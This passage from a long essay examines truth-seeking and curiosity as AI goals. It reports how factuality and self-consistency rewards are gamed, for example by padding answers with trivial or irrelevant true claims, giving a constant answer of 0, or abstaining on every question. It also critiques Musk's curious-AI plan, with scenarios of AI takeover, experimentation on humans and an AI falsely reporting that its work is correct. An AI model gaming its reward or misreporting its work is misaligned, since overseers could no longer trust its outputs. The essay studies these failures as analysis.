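They find that the chance of another breakthrough depends mostly on how recent the last one was. When an agent tries more and more complex models of some data, each further bit of complexity without a breakthrough roughly halves the chance that another will come. The size and number of earlier breakthroughs hardly matter.

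How much progress the agent should expect depends on its assumptions about where the data come from. Suppose its best description so far takes 200 bits and it has tried all models of up to 100 bits. If it assumes the data came from someone typing at random, it should expect another breakthrough to bring the final description to about 198 bits, compared with about 150 if it assumes they came from a computer running a randomly typed program. A breakthrough is also about 99 times as likely under the second assumption. Under a third assumption, which penalises long-running programs, the chance of further progress is close to zero.

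The proofs involve running times too long for any physical computer, so Herrmann and Schmidhuber also ran every short program in three simple computing systems. In the largest test, they ran about 2.3 billion programs for up to 100,000 steps each. Recent progress again predicted further progress, though the penalty for long running times made less difference than in the theory.

This result would help an agent faced with encrypted data and no key, since it implies that the agent should give up after a long time without progress. But it doesn't help against a box that reveals its keys, because an agent that has just opened such a box has had a very recent breakthrough. The rule also describes averages over data from very general sources, while the agent built the box to produce breakthroughs.

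Herrmann and Schmidhuber address the objection that a good predictor should consider what the data are about, not only the record of progress. They reply that an experienced agent will develop different expectations for different kinds of data, such as noise or mathematical proofs. But an agent that has opened a hundred boxes has excellent evidence that the next one will also yield progress, so a better forecast only leads it to the perverse optimum sooner.

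They leave open what kind of world would allow progress to continue forever. Living things and the weather seem to offer new patterns at every scale, but so do the Mandelbrot set, a fractal that a few lines of code can draw, and Conway's Game of Life, in which simple rules produce complicated patterns on a grid. An agent can run the Game of Life on its own hardware, and it would have no reason to study the weather if the game gave it more compression for less effort.

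## Language models and theorem generators rewarded for true output

Researchers already reward language models for making true statements and other programs for proving theorems that the programs themselves generated. Some of these systems have reached the same perverse optima as the imaginary agents that collect facts about sand.

### Factual precision

A long answer from a language model usually mixes true and false claims, so evaluators score the claims one at a time. In FActScore, a metric that Sewon Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, one program splits the answer into short sentences that each convey one piece of information. Another looks for support for each sentence in a source such as Wikipedia. The score is the answer's factual precision:

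factual precision = supported claims / all claims

When an answer is scored by the share of its claims that are supported, one with 40 supported claims out of 50 scores 80%, while one that makes a single safe claim scores 100%, even if it repeats that claim fifty times. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, give the example of a biography of Joe Biden that repeats "Biden is a human" ten times and gets a perfect score. They found that models trained to produce obvious or repetitive text could easily score above 80% without conveying any substantial knowledge.

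Checking each claim separately also misses errors in how claims are combined. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) gives the example of a paragraph that mixes up two men called Dick Hanley, one known for American football and the other for swimming. Wikipedia supports each claim for one man or the other, so the paragraph scores 100%, although the person it describes doesn't exist.

TruthfulQA, an earlier test released by Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans in 2021, consists of questions that many people get wrong because of common misconceptions. An answer counts as truthful if it contains no false claims, so "I have no comment" counts as truthful for every question. The designers therefore separately scored whether each answer was informative.

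Jiang and colleagues' repair selects which claims to check. It drops any claim that another selected claim implies, which removes repetitions, and weights the rest by how surprising they are to someone who already knows the obvious facts. For biographies, these facts might include that the subject is a person, exists and breathes, so "Biden is a human" would have almost no weight. The repair also stops a model from earning credit by covering every possibility. An answer claiming both that a coin lands heads and that it lands tails would score 50% under plain precision but scores 0 under the repair.

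This is a practical version of weighting truths by their content, and it also lets irrelevant truths through. A footballer's biography could list his shirt number in every match he played. These claims are surprising, distinct and easy to support, so they would pass the filter. An optional setting also checks whether each sentence is relevant, which would exclude the shirt numbers but requires a judgement about what the reader wanted to know.

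### Training models to be factual

In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) found that models learn to fool a metric in training, which doesn't follow from people being able to fool it on purpose. At Meta, they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model using VeriScore, an automatic checker that looks for evidence on the web.

Their simpler methods trained the model to imitate its own most precise answers. This raised average precision from 45% to 56% but cut the number of supported claims per answer from 23.5 to 17.5. When they instead trained on pairs of better and worse answers, they had to match the lengths within each pair. The more precise answer tended to be shorter, so the model would otherwise have learned to write much shorter answers.

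Rewarding detail as well led to answers that strayed from the question. In an early experiment, the model described Leon Wildes as an immigration attorney, said that details of his work weren't readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Chen and colleagues also imagine a model that answers every prompt with the same Wikipedia article, which would score very well for both precision and detail.

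Their final reward has three parts:

reward = F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μR

F is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims. R is 1 if a language model judge prefers the trained model's answer to the original model's, and 0 otherwise. λ sets the weight given to detail, and μ sets the weight given to the judge's preference. The table shows the results with different parts of the reward switched on. The last column shows how often a different judge, GPT-4o, preferred the trained model's answers to the original's.

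| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and judge | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The model trained for precision and detail had the highest precision in the table and the second-highest number of supported claims, but GPT-4o judged its answers the worst. Chen and colleagues found that the model had added general statements that were correct but had little to do with the question.

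Oddly, rewarding precision alone did not make answers less detailed. The "+ 1" in the formula, which prevents division by zero, may be part of the reason. An answer whose claims are all supported earns 0.5 with one claim, 0.9 with nine and 0.98 with 49, so a model gains by saying more as long as it stays accurate.

The last two rows differ only in λ, and the formula suggests why the larger value brought the problem back. The judge's preference is worth μ = 0.1. With natural logarithms, an answer that loses the judge's preference can make up for it with about 2.7 times as many supported claims at the same precision when λ = 0.1, but needs about 22,000 times as many when λ = 0.01.

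When the reward included the judge's preference but no separate term for detail, training made the model much more accurate without making it less helpful. This success depended on the judge as well as on precision. During training, the original Llama model served as the judge and decided which of two answers was better. The researchers didn't have people check the results because human verification costs an estimated $4 per answer.

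*Only Say What You Know* (2026) describes a stricter, all-or-nothing reward that penalises an answer for any factual inconsistency. If each claim has an independent 95% chance of being right, an answer with 10 claims has a 60% chance of containing no errors and one with 50 claims has an 8% chance, so this reward strongly favours brevity. Training usually also penalises the model for moving far from its original behaviour, which limits how short the answers become. The method in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares answers with a checklist of facts prepared in advance for each question, and adds separate rewards for readability and conciseness.

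Evaluators face similar choices when they compare finished models. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) reports that, on one set of everyday questions, methods that produce long answers lose 11 to 15 points of precision when only relevant claims are counted. On the same questions, the method FAITH has a precision of 0.101 if answers with no claims score zero, and 0.781 if the evaluator leaves them out. If these are averages over answers, about 87% of FAITH's answers contained no claim to check.

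The checker also makes mistakes, mostly by rejecting claims it should accept. Where two human annotators agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. A true claim gets the same label as a false one if the search finds no support for it. Training on this signal therefore rewards a model for choosing well-documented truths over obscure ones, even when the user needs an obscure one.

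### Guessing and silence

On short questions with one right answer, irrelevance is less of a problem, but the model still has to choose between guessing and admitting it doesn't know. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked an open model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. They argue that most tests encourage guessing, because a right answer earns a point while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. Even a guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right therefore scores higher on average than "I don't know".

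They propose stating a threshold t in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is c, its expected score for answering is

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t) = (c − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only when c is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 points at t = 0.75 and 9 points at t = 0.9. A model with an 80% chance of being right gains an average of 0.6 points at t = 0.5 and 0.2 at t = 0.75, but loses an average of 1 point at t = 0.9.

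The formula doesn't determine t, which depends on how bad an error is compared with a missing answer. Setting t involves the same choice as in the widget inspector example. A later version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, points out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the capacity limit of a lift. Kalai and colleagues think it is impractical to work out the real harm for every question and user, so they would accept somewhat arbitrary thresholds as long as the question states them.

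Some training methods set a confidence threshold for answering without stating it. TruthRL gives 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. *TIAR* (2026) notes that this fixes the threshold at 0.5 for every question, regardless of difficulty.

In the later version of their paper, Kalai and colleagues gave 4,326 factual questions to four leading models of late 2025, and tested a simple precaution in which the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. For Gemini 3 Pro, this cut right answers from 71% to 61%, and the published scores imply that it cut wrong answers from about 28% to 9%. The precaution therefore raises the model's score if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about half a point, and lowers it if the penalty is smaller. When the researchers stated penalties of 3 and 9 points in the questions, all four models answered too often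 without the precaution and scored below zero, which is worse than never answering.

A prompt's wording can also make a model abstain more often without making it respond to the penalty for wrong answers. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four small open models on short factual questions. With a stated threshold of 0.75, they abstained 20% of the time on average. Adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that line in place, however, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the abstention rate by only 0.8 percentage points.

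Moon then told the models how likely their own answer was to be correct, so that they only had to compare that probability with the threshold. Their responsiveness to the threshold was 0.037, on a scale where 0 means ignoring it and 1 means following the rule exactly. These models had only 3 to 8 billion parameters, whereas the four larger models in the other study did abstain more at higher thresholds. Still, a developer who looked only at how often a model abstains could easily mistake habitual abstention for a response to the risk of being wrong.

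Penalising wrong answers can train a model to abstain permanently. Suppose a model would be right in 30% of its attempts. At t = 0.75, it expects to lose 1.8 points per answer and nothing for abstaining, so training favours abstention. If training compares several attempts at the same question, as it did in the household tasks, then once every attempt is an abstention, they all score 0 and there is nothing to reinforce. The model then avoids every penalty by never attempting the task, like an agent that stays in a dark room. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) analyses this collapse as a caveat to Kalai and colleagues' proposal.

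*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) avoids choosing a single threshold during training. The model always gives an answer along with a confidence p, and abstains afterwards if p is below whatever threshold applies. Let v be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward is

v − (p − v)²

The second term is the Brier loss. The whole formula also results, up to a constant and a change of scale, from awarding t points for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer, then averaging the score uniformly over t from 0 to 1. If a model reports its true chance c of being right, its expected reward is c², so an answer more likely to be right always has a higher expected reward.

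The correctness term is essential. If the reward were only the negative Brier loss, a model could get a perfect score by giving a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0. Even with both terms, if the Brier loss had twice the weight of correctness, a deliberately wrong answer would score 0, while an honest attempt with a 40% chance of being right would score −0.08 on average. The analysis of collapse reaches the same conclusion, that correctness must carry more weight than honesty about confidence.

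Averaging lets a hospital and a quiz team use the same model with different thresholds. It still requires some judgement about errors, because someone has to decide how much each threshold counts. The paper also considers an average that emphasises thresholds near 0 and 1, which leads to a different score.

### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

All these rewards require somebody to know the right answer, or at least look for evidence. To avoid this, some researchers reward a model for agreeing with itself. The model answers a question many times, the most common answer counts as correct, and each attempt that gave it earns a point.

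Rewarding the most common answer can work if that answer is usually right. Suppose a model answers correctly in 40% of its attempts and spreads the rest over many wrong answers. The training then pushes the 40% towards 100%. But if a single wrong answer appears in 45% of the attempts, the same training pushes the right answer towards 0%. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves the general result that the model converges on whichever answer it was initially most likely to give.

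*From the Inside Out* (2026) followed this process in a model trained on problems from a 2024 mathematics competition. The share of attempts that agreed rose much faster than in training with the true answers, but accuracy did not rise with it.

A model can get even more agreement by ignoring the question. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, trained on science problems with a majority-vote reward. By training step 846, it was giving the final answer 0 to unrelated problems, including how much sucrose to dissolve in 100 grams of water to reach a given concentration and the maximum speed of a wheel. Its written reasoning reached the correct result in both cases (68.4 grams for the sucrose), but it still answered 0. Since every attempt agreed, each earned the full reward of 1.

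Other researchers reward a model for its own certainty, measured from the probabilities it gives to the words it writes. A model can raise this reward by solving problems better, but also by becoming more certain of the answers it already gives. *Co-rewarding* (2025) compares this reward and majority voting with training on true answers. Majority voting led to a sharp decline in performance in all three models tested. Yet the paper's benchmark scores for the two rewards are mostly only a few points below those for true answers, and occasionally above them. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) argues that majority-vote rewards track rewards for verified answers. These findings are compatible if such training mostly reinforces correct answers at first and performance collapses later.

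### Programs that invent theorems

In formal mathematics, a proof assistant such as Lean checks every step of a proof, so a program doesn't have to rely on votes or web searches, and a false theorem earns nothing. This also makes formal mathematics a good place to study interest separately from truth. Lean accepts 17 + 26 = 43 as well as deep theorems, so a program that earns a point per theorem can score by proving only sums and padded disjunctions. Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, notes that Claude formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean in eleven days, largely on its own, and argues that as programs generate results more easily, the hard part is choosing among them.

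Designers of self-play systems use difficulty to exclude such theorems. In these systems, a conjecturer proposes statements and a prover tries to prove them. *LeanConjecturer* (2025) describes the Self-play Theorem Prover (Kefan Dong and Tengyu Ma, 2025), whose conjecturer is meant to produce statements that are "barely provable" for the current prover. Statements that the prover always proves are too easy to be useful for training, and those it never proves may be false. Designers can also filter statements with less computation by first running a standard automatic proof method and discarding everything it can prove.

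Difficulty is a sensible target for training a prover but a poor measure of how interesting a statement is. Suppose the system accepts statements that the prover proves in one to four of 16 attempts. If the prover has an independent 80% chance of proving each of ten dull facts, it will prove a statement that joins all ten with "and" in about 11% of attempts, or roughly two of 16. The conjecturer can therefore build an acceptable statement out of dull ones. *LeanConjecturer* also reports that the Self-play Theorem Prover tended to concentrate on particular topics even when it started from varied ones.

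*A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (2026) represents theorems as points on a graph and links two theorems only if they are about equally hard for every prover in a given class. A simple conjecturer then moves at random along these links. The links depend only on how often provers succeed, so a dull theorem can be linked to an important one of equal difficulty.

Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026), in *Compression is all you need*, look for a measure of interestingness within mathematics itself. They argue that the mathematics people value is a tiny part of everything provable, distinguished by how well definitions compress it. Their simplest example is place notation. Writing a million as single strokes takes a million symbols, but only a few with names for ten, a hundred and so on.

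They tested the idea on Mathlib, a large library of mathematics written for Lean. An entry's "wrapped" length is its length as written, using the library's other definitions and theorems. Its "unwrapped" length is the number of basic symbols it would contain if every reference were replaced with what it stands for. Typical wrapped lengths stay at about 50 to 120 tokens however many layers of definitions lie underneath, while unwrapped length roughly doubles with each layer. The longest entry when unwrapped would have about 10¹⁰⁴ symbols.

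From these lengths they derive two measures that could guide a program exploring mathematics:

reductive compression = unwrapped length / wrapped length

deductive compression = wrapped length of the proof / wrapped length of the statement

The first measure, reductive compression, is high where definitions save a lot of space, and the second is high where a short statement needs a long proof. Both have perverse optima. For example, the Mathlib entry for the fact that zero is infinitesimal has a wrapped length of 8 and an unwrapped length of 3.6 × 10³¹, so its reductive compression is about 4.5 × 10³⁰. Nearly all of this comes from the definitions the entry mentions. Aksenov and colleagues acknowledge that such special cases contribute little compression of their own, and that the measure could push a program towards abstraction for its own sake.

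A program could exploit a reward for deductive compression by producing theorems that are short to state but long to prove. One example is the theorem that a formal system contains no proof of 0 = 1 shorter than k symbols. A few symbols are enough to name an enormous k, but any proof of the theorem within the system has a length of at least roughly the square root of k. The program could therefore raise its score without limit by choosing larger values of k. There is one such theorem for every k, and at most a few would interest a logician.

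Another example is a theorem stating that no combination of values satisfies a given logical formula. For a typical formula of this kind, the shortest proof is believed to be exponentially longer than the formula, because one essentially has to check every combination. Aksenov and colleagues place such theorems outside the mathematics people value, but deductive compression rewards short statements with long proofs.

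Their proposed refinement adapts PageRank, the method Google used to rank web pages by their links. At each step, an imaginary walker in the library either follows a reference from the current entry to something it relies on, or jumps to a random entry, favouring highly compressed ones. An entry's score is the share of time the walker spends there, so theorems that support other valuable mathematics rank highly.

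This method is better than compression alone, since few other theorems rely on the fact that there is no short proof of 0 = 1 for one particular k. But if one entry has an astronomically high compression score, almost every jump will lead to it. Aksenov and colleagues warn that the method needs tuning to keep the walker from spending all its time at such entries or at the axioms. A program that writes its own library could also add thousands of corollaries that cite the same lemma, much as website owners once created pages to link to their own sites.

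Aksenov and colleagues left the comparison with human judgements for later work. Gangloff has since compared related measures with human judgements, using 3,205 theorems that Mathlib's contributors had listed as main results. He calculated how often each measure ranked a listed theorem above an unlisted one from the same branch of mathematics, where guessing would give 50%. The ratio of proof length to statement length scored 68.5%. Measures of how much later theorems used a result scored 58.1%, which is discouraging for a ranking built on references, although Gangloff did not test the PageRank version here. A combination of features of the statement and proof scored 78.3%, and adding a language model's assessment raised this to 81.3%.

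Different groups also agreed more than one might expect. A single set of feature weights worked nearly as well as separate weights for the contributors' main results, curated lists of famous theorems and named theorems. The weights favour short statements with long proofs that draw on many branches of mathematics. Because Gangloff scores each feature by rank, an astronomically long proof counts for no more than the longest proof in the library, which makes the trick with k less effective. But the weights come from theorems that people chose to write down, and a program rewarded for a high score would have a strong incentive to look for theorems unlike those.

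## Would a maximally truth-seeking AI protect humanity?

Elon Musk's plan for a safe AI is to build one that tries to understand the universe. He expects AI to become far more intelligent than people, and thinks nobody will be able to control it after that. He hopes such an AI would still keep humanity because it would find a universe with people in it more interesting than one without them.

### The argument from 2023 to 2026

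Musk made this argument before he launched his AI company, xAI. In an April 2023 interview, described in Fox News' *Elon Musk sits down exclusively with Tucker Carlson*, he announced a "TruthGPT" that would try to understand the universe. He thought it would be unlikely to annihilate humans because they are an interesting part of the universe. Man of Many reported that he compared this to how people protect chimpanzees.

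Musk launched xAI in July 2023 and explained its purpose in two online talks. In the first, covered in NBC San Diego's *Musk Discusses His New Company XAI, 'Superintelligence,' and China*, he predicted that a "maximally curious" AI would be "pro-humanity". In the second, quoted in Shin's (2023) *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I*, he said that all the planets, moons and asteroids of the solar system combined are probably less interesting than humanity. In a transcript on Readwise, he describes seeking truth as trying to minimise the error between what one believes and what is true. An AI with only that objective could retreat to a dark room, where there is little to be wrong about, so his argument depends largely on the AI's curiosity.

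The fullest version comes from a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. It has roughly four steps:

1. An AI that wants to understand the universe has to seek truth, because a deluded mind only thinks it understands.
2. It also has to be curious and to exist, so it will want intelligence to survive and spread, in more kinds as well as larger amounts.
3. Humanity, including whatever it may become, is more interesting than its absence.
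4. So the AI will preserve humanity and want to see it grow.

Musk told Patel that these are probabilities, not certainties. To refute him, critics therefore have to show that a curious AI would probably find something better to do than keep people alive and free, rather than just describe one way things could go wrong. Some critics also doubt that training could give an AI this goal at all, but his argument is strongest if we assume that it could.

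### Accurate beliefs and honest behaviour

The first step is hard to dispute, but it isn't enough to support Musk's conclusion. An engineer needs true beliefs about thrust to launch either a satellite or a warhead. Patel pointed out that physicists in Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union also discovered new physics. Musk replied that they must have sought the truth for their work to succeed, and that people stuck in a system will do physics within it. His reply explains how they could be good physicists, but not why being good at physics would make an AI care about people.

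An AI with accurate beliefs may also tell people falsehoods. Patel described an AI that designs a rocket engine too complicated for engineers to check, and earns its reward by falsely reporting that the design is right. Musk answered that reality is the best verifier, since a badly designed rocket blows up. But a test flight exposes a false report only if the fault shows up in the test. The AI could know exactly how the engine works and still mislead people about what it had done. Musk also wants tools that trace an AI's reasoning and find where it made a mistake or tried to deceive. Such tools are a sensible precaution, but they wouldn't need to look for deception if truth-seeking guaranteed honesty.

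Musk often cites HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, to show the danger of making an AI lie. On his reading, HAL has orders to take the astronauts to a monolith without letting them know about it, and concludes that it has to deliver them dead. Musk blames incompatible instructions, but the two orders are compatible, since delivering dead astronauts satisfies both. Mowshowitz reads the story as being about an AI that gives people what they asked for instead of what they wanted. On that reading, HAL is much like the robot that floods a workshop to make sure it fills a cauldron. Nobody told HAL to keep the crew alive, and an AI whose mission is to understand the universe hasn't been told to keep people alive either.

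### More interesting than what?

Patel said that understanding the universe, spreading intelligence and spreading humans looked like three separate goals. Musk expects humans to eventually have less than 1% of all intelligence, so intelligence could survive and spread without them. Protecting humanity therefore depends mostly on the third step.

Musk usually compares people with rocks. Mowshowitz objects that a maximiser would compare people with every other use of the same resources, including things nobody has thought of yet. Patel similarly asked why the AI wouldn't prefer whatever it could turn people into.

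Musk's best argument is that eliminating humanity would allow only a minuscule increase in the number of robots, all identical, and would lose the information associated with humanity. The Earth receives about one two-billionth of the Sun's light, so an AI with solar panels all around the Sun could leave the Earth its sunlight and give up less than a billionth of its power. Humanity would therefore only have to be more interesting than the extra robots this power could run, not more interesting than a whole solar system of robots.

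Mowshowitz replies that the AI could make its robots different from one another. This weakens Musk's answer but doesn't defeat it if new varieties of robot also become less interesting after the first few million. Alternatives that never lose their value would be a bigger problem. An agent rewarded for compression progress can build boxes that encrypt data and later reveal the key, and the billionth box yields as much reward as the first. Even the small share of the Sun's light that reaches the Earth could power a great many of these boxes. Musk's answer therefore works only if the AI loses interest in everything except people.

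His answer also works better for an AI that has already spread through the solar system. An AI still confined to Earth has to share land, factories and power stations with people, so removing humans could free a large share of the resources it can reach.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that an AI that cared about truth above all else would be lethal, because happy, healthy and free people aren't an efficient means of producing truths. They make this argument in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

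In 2023, one could have replied that human brains were very efficient. At the xAI launch, Musk estimated that a good novelist uses about 10 watts for higher thought, while 10 megawatts of computer chips couldn't write a better novel. But even if brains kept that advantage, an AI that wanted only people's discoveries would have a reason to change how they live, because free people spend most of their time on other things.

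This is a strong objection to keeping people as scientists. Musk mostly wants the AI to keep them as something to study, and their inefficiency matters much less for that purpose.

### Dissection, simulation and boredom

Things that people study often fare badly. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander gives the example of fruit flies, which fascinate many scientists but seldom benefit from being studied. He suggests that a curious AI might keep people in tanks, or let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group. He adds that it might find suffering more interesting than happiness. Shin mentions the short story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", in which a computer has killed everyone except five people, whom it keeps alive to torture.

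One of Musk's own theories supports this objection. In one of the July 2023 talks, he said that the most entertaining outcome is the most likely, "as seen by a third party, not the participants", and inferred that the dispute over Taiwan would probably "get hot". By this standard, a war can be more interesting than peace, and an AI that wanted interesting events would have a reason to start one.

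Leaving society intact may also be an inefficient way to study it. Alexander imagines the AI dissecting a few thousand people to learn the basic principles, then running simulations. The simulated people could be as crude as the residents in the computer game SimCity, who have little more than preferences about traffic, if that answered the AI's questions more efficiently.

A truth-seeking AI might also lose interest in contented humans once it had studied them. Alexander notes that scientists have occasionally built colonies of very contented rats to see what would happen, and after finding out, went back to experiments such as measuring how long rats struggle before drowning.

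An example with invented numbers shows how much it would help humanity that, as Musk argues, people take few resources to keep. Suppose that studying humanity yields 100 units of understanding in the first century and half as much in each century after that, while the best other use of the same resources always yields 1 unit. The AI keeps humanity for seven centuries, because the eighth would yield only about 0.8 units. If people took a thousandth of the resources to keep, the alternative would yield a thousandth as much, and the AI would keep humanity for 17 centuries, only ten more. The gain will be similarly modest whenever the understanding gained from studying humanity shrinks by a constant proportion each century.

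Musk would presumably reject the assumption that the AI's interest shrinks. He says the AI will want to know where humanity is going, and a civilisation that keeps inventing things might be as informative in its hundredth century as in its first. That is plausible for human historians, but less clear for the AI Musk has in mind, which would have a million times humanity's intelligence. Such an AI might learn to predict most of what people do. The rest might be as random as coin tosses, and an AI rewarded for learning would gain nothing by watching it.

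### An unrepeatable subject

The most promising reply to the dissection and simulation objections is that humanity exists only once. A biologist who kills a fruit fly can breed another, but nobody can rerun human history. According to 虎嗅网's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026), a Chinese summary of Musk's October 2026 interview with the biographer Walter Isaacson, a curious AI would treat human civilisation as a valuable sample of evolution.

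A simulation of people may be wrong in ways that only a comparison with real people would reveal. An AI that had destroyed humanity could never make that comparison. It also can't know which questions it will later investigate, and no scan records everything. A careful truth-seeker should therefore be very reluctant to destroy the only humanity it can study, especially when preserving it takes so few resources.

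But this mainly gives the AI a reason to wait. The knowledge-seeking agent with a lever that might trap it forever had a reason to explore the rest of the building first, then pull the lever. Similarly, each time the simulation passes a test, the AI has less to gain from keeping the original for further tests.

The reply also gives an AI more reason to preserve humanity as a species than to protect individual people. A zoo can preserve a species with a small breeding population, and an AI might decide that a few thousand people on an island were enough. It could no longer study large cities, but it might already have learned what it wanted from them.

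If the AI wants to see how humanity develops by itself, it has to leave people undisturbed. It couldn't keep them in tanks or assign them to control groups, but it also couldn't help them, just as a naturalist studying how a herd survives a drought doesn't bring water. Musk has said he wants an age with no shortage of goods and services, yet an AI that supplied them would be interfering with the development it wanted to observe. The AI would also learn how humanity develops by itself if it watched humanity go extinct.

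Musk's comparison with chimpanzees has the same weakness. Patel noted that people try to understand the universe without expanding chimpanzees' territory. Musk replied that people could have exterminated chimpanzees but have set up protected zones for them. When Patel asked whether this was the best humans could hope for, Musk said he thought Grok, xAI's model, would care about expanding human civilisation.

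He sounds less hopeful in the Isaacson interview. In the excerpts translated in 钛媒体's *马斯克最新访谈*, he again says that a curious AI would support humanity to see how it evolves. But he also says that a vastly more intelligent AI probably wouldn't care about people and might leave them to live much as people leave chimpanzees in the jungle, in which case humanity would survive but without the growth described in the fourth step.

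Chimpanzees are endangered, and laboratories used them in medical experiments for decades, so their example is doubtful evidence that a curious AI would even keep humans alive. Many of the people who protect chimpanzees do so out of sympathy as well as curiosity. The example therefore supports giving an AI concern for weaker creatures more than it supports making it curious.

### Whose morality?

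Musk also argues that the alternatives are worse, because developers who program morality into an AI have to decide whose morality to use. Alexander has some sympathy with this and finds it creepy to program one person's or culture's values into an AI. But he points out that Musk is still deciding what the AI's goal should be, just indirectly and in a way he can't take back later.

Alexander would rather start with an AI that follows orders. Musk could order such an AI to be curious, then tell it to stop if it began vivisecting people. An AI whose only goal was curiosity would have no reason to obey. Obedience raises the question of whose orders the AI should follow, but it lets people correct a mistake.

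Musk would answer that no one can keep giving orders to something so much more intelligent. This also makes sense of his remark to employees that AI will inevitably escape human control, and that his company therefore has to build it before others do. Landymore (2026) reports the remark in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible* and asks why it would matter who builds an uncontrollable machine first. It could matter a great deal if the builder chooses the values that the machine keeps afterwards.

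But this raises the standard the values have to meet. Musk described his goal to Patel as the best he could think of. That may be good enough for a first attempt that people can revise, but it is a weak basis for a choice they can never reverse. Rob Bensinger, whom Mowshowitz quotes, denies that people have to make this choice, since they can still call for an international ban on developing superintelligent AI.

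Musk also worries that a small change could turn a moral AI into its opposite. People call this the Waluigi effect, after Luigi's villainous video game counterpart. Alexander sees little evidence for the effect and notes that a curious AI would be no safer from it. An inverted version of Musk's AI might sterilise the Earth because it preferred boring moon dust to interesting cities.

### One trait or the only goal

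Alexander calls understanding the universe an admirable goal, but says it can't be the whole plan for making AI safe. Most of the objections apply only if it is the whole plan. Dissecting people is attractive to an AI that gives no weight to what happens to them. A medical researcher may be intensely curious about a disease and still refuse to infect a patient, because curiosity isn't their only motive.

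Truth-seeking is clearly useful as one trait among others. An AI that wants to cure a patient needs the right diagnosis, and one that believes comforting falsehoods about its own work is dangerous even if it means well. But the trait makes an AI better at pursuing whatever else it wants, so the value of truth-seeking depends on those other aims.

Musk moves between the two claims. He told Patel that the mission of understanding the universe "necessarily" means spreading consciousness, but also that he would remind Grok to expand human consciousness. Grok wouldn't need the reminder if the first statement were right. If the reminder gives Grok a separate concern for people, their protection may come from that concern rather than from the mission.

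He also made the more modest claim that trying to build a truth-seeking AI is better than not trying. This may be true if the alternative is an AI with no interest in people, since a curious AI has at least some reason to keep them alive. Alexander suspects that trying is worse, because he thinks the goals closest to good curiosity, which training might produce by mistake, are unusually bad. An AI with one of those goals might experiment on people, while an AI that wanted only to make paperclips might kill everyone but would have little reason to experiment on them first.

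Adding a second goal helps only if it has enough weight. In the earlier example, humanity became less rewarding than the alternative in the eighth century. If the AI also valued humanity's existence at 2 units a century, it would keep humanity while the alternative yielded only 1. But if it later discovered a use for the same resources that yielded 5 units, it would choose that use instead. A designer could prevent this by forbidding such trades, however much the AI stood to learn. The designer would still have to specify what the AI must protect, since a few thousand people on an island would be enough to keep humanity in existence.

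## Which truths matter, and who decides what is true

Telling an AI to seek the truth leaves open which truths it should look for and who checks what it reports. Attempts to say which truths matter have led to a regress, because each fix adds a term that also needs defining. An AI scored on how many true beliefs it has can pad the total with trivial ones, so the truths must also be informative. Random digits are informative in the technical sense, so the truths must also be significant, and then someone has to specify to whom. Checking the answers is also a problem, because training rewards a system for whatever an evaluator marks as true, and evaluators make mistakes.

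### Truths that interest people

Alston's restriction to truths that matter to us stops the regress at human interests, and Goldman adopted a similar one in 2002. Grimm asks why some truths interest people in the first place. A patient in a doctor's waiting room could count the motes of dust on the table and learn that there are 53. Kvanvig and Lynch would say that even this truth has some value, but that people with limited time have better things to do. Grimm replies that counting dust would seem just as pointless to someone immortal.

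Grimm compares wanting truth to wanting to read. Somebody may want to read *Don Quixote* for its own sake and have no wish to read the fine print in a Sears catalogue. They value reading things that are funny and poignant, and *Don Quixote* is both. In the same way, people can want a truth for its own sake because of what it is about.

Grimm then looks for the kinds of question that attract people even when nothing practical depends on the answer. Grimm traces some curiosity, such as wondering what a stranger in a café is reading, to practical concerns. Purely intellectual curiosity starts when people are puzzled and ask "Why this rather than that?", as when somebody wonders why the tide is sometimes high and sometimes low.

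This is plausible as a description of people, but as a scoring rule it would again reward truths about grains of sand. An agent can ask why two grains are three millimetres apart rather than four, and it can ask a similar question about every other pair. Grimm quotes Alston's remark that one can seek an explanation on any subject whatever. One could exclude the questions about sand because they don't puzzle anybody, but then human puzzlement would decide which truths count, regardless of the form of the question.

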